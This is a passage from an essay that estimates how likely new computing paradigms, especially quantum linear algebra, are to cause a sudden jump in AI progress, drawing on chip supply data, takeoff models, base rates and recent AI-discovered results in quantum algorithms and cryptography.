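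Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A new processor that needed the same memory and packaging would have to take them from GPUs, so it would increase total computing power only if it did more with each unit of memory than GPUs do. A processor built from different materials might not compete for these supplies, but someone would first have to build a factory to make it.

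Software also takes time to adapt to new hardware. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three to four years to spread widely, even though they change only how many bits a chip uses for each number. A chip that required new programs or new kinds of model would probably take longer.

The chips then need a building with power, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. New chips could go into existing buildings sooner if they fitted the racks and cooling systems. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 without any new paradigm, a rate equivalent to a tenfold increase in just under two years.

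Chips already installed dilute the gain at first. The table below assumes that a new chip has ten times the price-performance of its rivals and takes 1% of spending on AI chips in its first year, 10% in its second and 50% in its third. It also assumes that sales of ordinary computing power would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current estimate, and that nobody retires old chips. The starting stock of computing power is set to 1.

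| End of year | Stock without the new chip | Stock with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 61 | 3.9 |

After two years, the tenfold gain has increased the world's AI computing power by only 56%. The slow start to sales causes most of this delay. Old chips contribute less to it, because sales are growing so fast that most of the stock is always less than a year old.

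Adoption can be much faster when the new chip comes from the market leader and runs existing software. In Epoch AI's sales data, Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, their first on the market, and 79% a year later. Over their first four quarters, they accounted for about half of spending. A chip ten times better that spread as quickly would make the stock of computing power 3.7 times larger within a year. But Blackwell was a new generation of an established product, made on existing production lines, and none of the alternatives to digital silicon has that advantage.

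Demand alone can also cause a surge. Epoch AI reports that sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for H100s.

### What takeoff models assume about hardware

Forecasters can use takeoff models to estimate what a jump in hardware would do, even though most of these models assume that hardware improves smoothly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) multiplied software efficiency, price-performance and spending to get the "effective compute" of the largest training run. Davidson defined takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is earlier than in most definitions, and ending when it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that getting from the start to the end would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though anything from 10 times to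 100 million times seemed plausible.

In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows about threefold a year and the takeoff lasts eight years. A tenfold hardware gain during the takeoff would cover a quarter of the distance and shorten the takeoff by about two years. The same gain before the 20% milestone would bring both milestones forward but leave the time between them about the same. In the full model, AI also speeds up research, and the median takeoff lasts about three years.

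The full model has no mechanism for a sudden new paradigm. In it, hardware price-performance doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. Davidson separately put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI progress around the human level at about 6%, but that estimate concerns AI capabilities, not chip speed.

Davidson reran the model's simulations with the typical training requirement lowered by a factor of 100,000, which is roughly like giving every company 100,000 times more computing power for training. The median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years earlier for each factor of ten. The median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Readers can try other values in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

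Dean's forecast for AI 2027 doesn't include a sudden jump either. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, with more efficient chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and greater chip production a factor of 1.65. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

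AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's earlier timelines model for AI 2027. At one team member's median settings, the projected date of a superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff accounted for about one year, and including the computing power that experiments need added about another. The largest part, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone.

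The 2026 version simulates the training runs needed to put software improvements into practice, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower. It still leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented speedup in chip production. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thinks including these would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

Ordinary evidence can move these forecasts as much as a breakthrough in chips would. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, although the model's assumptions about computing power had not changed since December. That shift is about as large as the one from a tenfold hardware gain, which equals 1.4 years of growth on the training trend.

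METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its predicted date depends most on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. The other parameters have modest effects.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives computing power a larger role. It forecasts AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, which slow down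 from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

The same equations also apply to a jump. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a permanent tenfold gain eventually puts AI 1.4 years ahead, as in the conversion table. About 0.8 years of this comes with the first larger training run, and the rest follows as extra experiments improve the algorithms. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, the gain would make it 2.6 times longer at first, and eventually 5.5 times longer, than it would otherwise be.

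The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models. In both, time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute, though the benefit seemed to level off for the largest models. This model also assumes that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

### Could AI companies use the extra computing power at once?

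If the new hardware ran existing programs, AI companies could immediately use much of it to train larger models by the same methods and run more copies of the models they had. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. With ten times the computing power, the same share could run about ten million. Extra copies can also make up for weaker models. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

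Ten times as many researchers, human or artificial, don't make ten times as many discoveries, because they duplicate work and wait for one another's results. Data could also run short, and neither Davidson's model nor the AI Futures Model treats data as a separate limit. If the new chips are cheaper but no faster, a company can buy more of them and run more experiments at once, but it can't necessarily finish a series of experiments any sooner when each depends on the last.

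Sceptics of a fast takeoff often argue that AI researchers would soon run out of computing power for experiments. This is a good objection to the idea that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, but if they are right, a hardware jump matters more, because new chips would supply the missing computing power. Forecasters who expect AI to improve itself quickly through software should expect new hardware to matter less. Davidson, for example, expected AI to get from human-level performance on all cognitive tasks to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly through better software. A chip still in the laboratory at the start of that year would probably arrive too late to speed up this progress.

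*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a model that can estimate how much time a sudden gain in hardware would save. In the model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so four times as much computing power only doubles the pace. The pace also rises as AI improves. With computing power doubling every six months, AI takes about 18 months to get from fully automated coding to outperforming top human experts in every scientific field. If research had ten times as much computing power from the first day, the same process would take about eight months. If the extra computing power came a year later, the process would take about 14 months, saving only four.

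## Turning the record into a probability: base rates, warning signs and reasons to depart from them

Forecasters can turn a count of past claims into a probability with Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If s out of n comparable claims succeeded, the estimated chance for the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* lists 11 laboratory claims, three of which are unrefuted. Laplace's rule of succession gives a new claim a (3 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 31%, chance of lasting. The rule adds one success and one failure to the record so that the estimate is never 0% or 100%, which no later evidence could change. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the cases were counted. On that assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 12% and 53%.

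The estimate also depends on how the forecaster classifies the claims. Moving D-Wave's claim from "unrefuted" to "challenged" lowers it to 23%, while counting every challenged claim as a survivor raises it to 46%. The claims also aren't all independent. If the four boson-sampling claims refuted with one algorithm count as one case, and the two surviving claims from one Google paper count as another, two of seven cases survive. The estimate barely changes, to 33%, but the 90% range widens to 11–60%.

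### Choosing the class

The 31% is the estimated chance that a laboratory claim, usually about a task chosen to suit the machine, will last. It is not the chance that the machine will speed up AI. For that, a closer reference class is the five older families of chips that rely on different physics or imitate the brain, none of which has come into wide use in AI. Laplace's rule gives the next such family a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of coming into wide use.

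Most of that 14% comes from the rule itself, because there are no successes to count. Adding half a success and half a failure, another common choice, gives 8%. Neither figure covers a set period. The five families have had about 130 years in total, so adding one imaginary success gives a rate of 0.8% a year, or about 7% over nine years. Half a success gives about 3%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new kind of chip could reasonably start in that range.

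### Counting each doubt once

The other approach is to estimate the probability of each of the six conditions for speeding up AI, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. It is easy to count the same doubt twice this way. Suppose a forecaster gives efficient error correction a 30% chance and has no other doubts. Without it, the overhead will cancel the speedup, and nobody will build a useful machine in time. Entering 30% for both conditions gives 9%, but the right answer is 30%, because assuming that the overhead is acceptable already implies that error correction works. The condition about the delivery date should then get 100%.

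Forecasters can make the same mistake by multiplying a base rate for the whole chain by the probability of one of its links. The record of the five chip families already includes failures caused by memory, manufacturing and signal conversion. Halving the 14% because a new chip might be hard to manufacture would count some of those failures again. Forecasters can avoid this by making the two estimates separately and then asking why they differ.

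### Testing the warning signs

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among claims that failed than among claims that lasted. The table below tests nine signs on 20 well-documented claims.

The ten that failed are the exponential speedups for principal components and for recommendations, Google's 53-qubit experiment, the first boson-sampling experiment, IBM's 127-qubit simulation, BlueQubit's peaked circuits, the 70-qubit experiment by IBM and Chicago, IBM's promise that its Condor chip would be an inflection point, Microsoft's promise of a commercial quantum computer by 2023, and HP's memristor computer. The ten that have lasted so far are Shor's algorithm, HHL, neural-network training on GPUs, Google's TPU, Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, IBM's promise of a 433-qubit chip, Google's 67-qubit experiment, Google's error-corrected memory, Google's Quantum Echoes experiment,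 and the memory advantage of quantum oracle sketching.

For a warning sign, a hit is a failed claim that had the sign, and a false alarm is a lasting claim that had it. For a favourable sign, hits are the lasting claims that had it and false alarms are the failed ones. The last column, (hits + 1)/(false alarms + 1), shows how far a sign should move the odds.

| Sign | Hits out of 10 | False alarms out of 10 | Present for GPUs and TPUs? | Factor |
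|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning signs** | | | | |
| Weak classical comparison | 5 | 3 | Both | 1.5 |
| Data loading left out | 2 | 1 | Neither | 1.5 |
| Extrapolated classical running time | 4 | 2 | Neither | 1.7 |
| Task designed for the machine | 5 | 4 | Neither | 1.2 |
| Component count in place of useful output | 1 | 1 | Neither | 1.0 |
| **Favourable signs** | | | | |
| Proved lower bound on classical methods | 3 | 0 | Neither | 4.0 |
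| Survived two years of attempts to match it | 5 | 2 | Both | 2.0 |
| Independent measurement of the gain | 2 | 0 | Both | 3.0 |
| Buyers switching | 2 | 0 | Both | 3.0 |

The warning signs are surprisingly poor at separating claims that failed from claims that lasted. Nine of the ten failed claims had at least one, but so did eight of the ten that lasted. Even this small difference may overstate how useful the signs are, because scoring the claims takes judgement and a weak baseline is easier to recognise after somebody has beaten it.

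A weak classical comparison is stronger evidence that a claimed gain is exaggerated than that it doesn't exist. Intel's better-tuned comparison greatly reduced the lead GPUs had shown in early tests, but GPUs still became the dominant hardware for AI. When the comparison is weak, forecasters should lower their estimate of the gain and then ask whether the smaller gain is still worth having.

Extrapolated running times can't separate good laboratory claims from bad ones, because almost all laboratory claims rely on them. Of the seven laboratory advantage claims in the test, four of the five that failed used extrapolated running times, as did both that lasted. Component counts are a warning sign about how useful a machine will be, not about whether it will arrive.

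The warning signs are more informative about AI. Nine of the 20 claims concerned a task designed for the machine, or a proof that relied on specially built data, and none of the nine has sped up AI. Neither has any of the three that left out data loading. But only two of the 20 claims have sped up AI, so this pattern could easily have exceptions.

A lower bound is a strong favourable sign only if it applies to what the machine actually does. Huang and colleagues explain that sampling accurately from most random circuits is hard for a classical computer under a widely believed assumption. Google's 2019 samples were far too noisy for this result to support Google's claim. Counting proofs about ideal versions of an experiment would reduce the factor for lower bounds from 4 to 1.7.

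Independent measurements and buyers had no false alarms, but they arrive late. By the time buyers have switched, there is little left to forecast.

### Updating the odds

Forecasters can combine a base rate with new evidence by multiplying the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a forecaster might start with odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%, that a new chip will cause a sudden jump. That lies between two estimates based on AI Impacts' data, which suggest that a single trend has roughly a 1% chance of a large jump within ten years and a 6% chance of a jump of any size. An independent test then confirms the gain, a result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 50, which is a probability of 3/53, or about 6%.

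Another equally strong and fully independent piece of evidence would raise it to 15%, and four such pieces in total would raise it to 62%. But evidence about the same chip is rarely independent. Ten news stories about one experiment count as one piece of evidence, and if buyers switch because of a published test, their switching multiplies the odds by less than three.

When the odds are already low, a warning sign changes the probability little. A sign that cuts the odds by a factor of 1.7 moves them from 1:50 to 1:85, which lowers the probability from 2% to 1.2%. The choice of reference class has a much larger effect, so forecasters should spend most of their effort on it.

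### Five criteria for a quantum advantage

Huang and colleagues propose five criteria for an ideal quantum advantage. It should be predictable, with good evidence for it before anyone builds the machine, and typical, holding for a substantial share of the cases people care about. It should be robust to noise and other departures from the theory, and verifiable, with output that someone can check efficiently. It should also be useful to a person who doesn't care whether the method is quantum.

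Even a soundly proven quantum advantage often doesn't hold in typical cases. Under standard assumptions, some quantum circuits are extremely hard to simulate, but most randomly built circuits are easy to simulate if the goal is to estimate simple properties of the output. Huang and colleagues write that most quantum advantages larger than a polynomial are not known to hold in typical cases.

Noise can completely eliminate a theoretical advantage. In theory, a million entangled sensors are a million times as precise as one sensor, while a million unentangled sensors are only a thousand times as precise. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that for many sensing tasks, even a little noise destroys this advantage as the number of sensors grows, and error correction can't restore it. Quantum computers, by contrast, can use error correction to avoid this problem.

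The table applies the criteria to three advantages.

| Criterion | Factoring | Random circuits | Quantum oracle sketching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Yes, if factoring is hard classically | Yes, under a standard assumption | Yes, for memory |
| Typical | Yes | Yes | Proved only for specially built data |
| Robust | With error correction | Only partly in today's machines | With error correction |
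| Verifiable | Yes, by multiplying the factors | Not directly at large sizes | Yes, by testing on new data |
| Useful | For breaking encryption | Barely | Unknown |

Meeting all five criteria wouldn't be enough to speed up AI, since factoring meets them but has nothing to do with AI. They also leave out when the machine will arrive, how many its makers can produce, and whether AI progress depends on it.

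Requiring a proof could also be too strict. Huang and colleagues point out that the classical algorithms with the strongest proofs have rarely become the most useful ones, and that large language models went far beyond theoretical predictions. Nobody proved that GPUs would beat every alternative. A proof makes a claim more credible, but forecasters shouldn't treat the lack of one as a refutation.

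### Advantages that classical computers can't predict

Huang and colleagues also prove that no efficient classical method can identify every quantum advantage in advance. Their theorem concerns whether running a given circuit on a quantum computer would do better than simulating it with Pauli propagation, a classical method that keeps track of simple terms and drops complicated ones.

A quantum computer can check whether the simulation usually agrees with the circuit by running the circuit on a modest number of random inputs and comparing the results. The proof shows that a classical program that could always do this check efficiently could be adapted to solve every problem a quantum computer solves efficiently. Most researchers believe no such program exists. Predicting an advantage over all classical methods, including undiscovered ones, is even harder.

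The theorem is a good reason to leave some probability for surprises, but it doesn't support any particular claim. It doesn't imply that the unpredictable advantages are common in AI, or useful at all, and people can still predict some individual cases, as Shor did with factoring. Somebody who argues that quantum computers will transform AI in ways nobody can foresee has explained why evidence might be missing but hasn't provided any.

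### What changes when AI makes the discoveries

The best argument against relying on these base rates is that nearly all the past cases come from a time when humans did the searching. AI now finds new quantum algorithms and proves limits on what they can do.

In November 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about lattices are so hard that the US government chose encryption standards based on them to resist quantum computers. These standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure because they are more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the new algorithm exploits this structure. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time grows roughly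 as

n^(c·log n),

where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. This is called quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential growth. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An exponential algorithm with 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

AI has found a large quantum speedup over known methods, but the speedup has no practical use yet. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use structured components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the new attack requires. More secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA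 also add components rather than enlarging them, so it doesn't help an attacker much that the new algorithm's operation count grows slowly with component size. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will become practical.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic's other three papers on lattices support the security of lattices. AI found another limit, the quartic lower bound for quantum linear algebra. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit the main result to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They used it and Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result to other tasks, then spent considerable effort rewriting the proofs so that experts could follow and check them.

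AI has also improved classical methods. The ordinary method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes a number of steps that grows as n³. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in October that the exponent can be reduced to 9/4, and in November that it can't go lower. An exponent of 9/4 would mean about 860 times fewer steps for matrices with 8,192 rows, ignoring constant factors. This is closer to what AI hardware does than any of the quantum results, but it may still not make AI cheaper. Huang and colleagues caution that the ordinary method has remained standard despite earlier improvements because it has smaller constant factors and uses fast memory well.

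### More lasting claims, or faster answers?

So far, there is much better evidence that AI settles claims faster than that it makes more of them hold up. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared its lattice results with cryptographers on 16 November. CIRG published its assessment two weeks later, and NIST, the US standards agency, issued a statement three days after that (NIST, 2026).

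Claims by human researchers about the same kind of problem have had a poor record. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) discusses a claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattices and quotes a comment that earlier ones had been wrong or had worked only in simple special cases. The 2024 algorithm also turned out to contain an error. In August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed another such algorithm. Other researchers responded with a theorem that seems to rule out the approach. Simon posted a revised version in October, and the other researchers have not withdrawn their theorem.

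The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a similar case. Aaronson recalls an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. The AI proof of November 2026 came with a computer-checked certificate. Blanc and colleagues, who had seen the proof beforehand, published their explanation of it one day after the announcement. The checking therefore took longer than a day, but it was still quick for such an old problem.

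Faster checking can make a record look worse even when the claims are just as good. Suppose 40% of claims are true and 30% of the false ones are refuted within a year. Then 82% of claims survive their first year, and 49% of the survivors are true. If AI raises the share of false claims refuted within a year to 80%, only 52% of claims survive, but 77% of those are true. Forecasters should therefore expect past survival times to overstate how long false claims will last, and should trust a claim more if it has survived a serious AI search for a refutation.

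Surviving human review is weaker evidence of soundness than it used to be. In May 2026, NIST advanced HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme based on lattices, to the third round of its selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry that reduces an attack on HAWK to a problem of roughly half the original dimension. Human researchers had already shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but did not think it affected HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the result as a significant weakening of HAWK, though it affected no systems in use.

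Proofs that rest on unproved assumptions also deserve a little less trust. CIRG mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. HHL's speedup rests on a different assumption, which nobody has refuted, but researchers' wide belief in an assumption is weaker evidence for it than it seemed a year ago.

AI could also raise the share of claims that hold up. Researchers can have AI attack a claim before they publish it, and more claims may come with proofs. AI could also find a quantum algorithm that suits neural networks, which human researchers have failed to do. To tell whether the share is rising, forecasters would need to know how often AI searches fail, because a list of successes alone doesn't give a success rate. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack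 and how much effort they spent.

AI can settle a mathematical question in days, but a new chip still needs a factory and a data centre. I would therefore change the base rates for theorems and algorithms much more than those for hardware.

### A forecast for quantum linear algebra

An enthusiast today might cite the quartic lower bound to claim that the speedup Chakrabarti and colleagues proved will accelerate AI, though they don't claim this themselves. A testable version is that, by 31 December 2035, quantum linear algebra will at least double the effective computing power of a leading AI company and thereby speed up AI progress.

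The table gives a sceptical and a generous estimate for each condition, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The numbers are judgements.

| Condition | Sceptical | Generous | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real against the best classical method | 95% | 99% | Proved lower bound |
| Applies to AI workloads | 2% | 15% | Covers regression and principal components, not language-model training |
| Survives data loading and error correction | 5% | 30% | Needs QRAM, which exists only as a design |
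| Built in time | 10% | 40% | IBM plans 200 logical qubits for 2029 and 2,000 for 2033 |
| Made in quantity | 30% | 70% | A quartic speedup may require many machines |
| AI progress depends on it | 70% | 90% | AI companies still want more computing power |
| **All six** | **0.002%** | **1.1%** | |

The second condition lowers the estimate most. The theorem relies on specially built matrices and concerns drawing one sample from a solution, while training has to produce billions of weights. The computation needed to build the data structures, which the theorem leaves out, belongs under the third condition. The first row already accounts for the proof, so multiplying the result by the factor of 4 for a proved lower bound would count it twice.

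The sceptical total is too low to believe. To reach it, a forecaster must make six pessimistic estimates and be certain that nobody will find another route, such as a new training method that suits quantum computers. The record of alternative chips suggested a 3% to 7% chance of coming into wide use over the same nine years, but that is easier than doubling a company's computing power. Most families of alternative chips also had working hardware, whereas nobody has built a large QRAM.

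A reasonable range is 0.1% to 2%, with a best guess of 0.5%, or odds of about 1 to 200. A working QRAM with a million entries and few errors should raise that considerably, to about 5% if such a result is ten times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A proof that the speedup holds for a realistic step in training a language model would matter even more, because it would address the weakest condition. If neither has happened by 2029, IBM's deadline for its first large error-corrected machine, that would be a sensible time to revisit the forecast.
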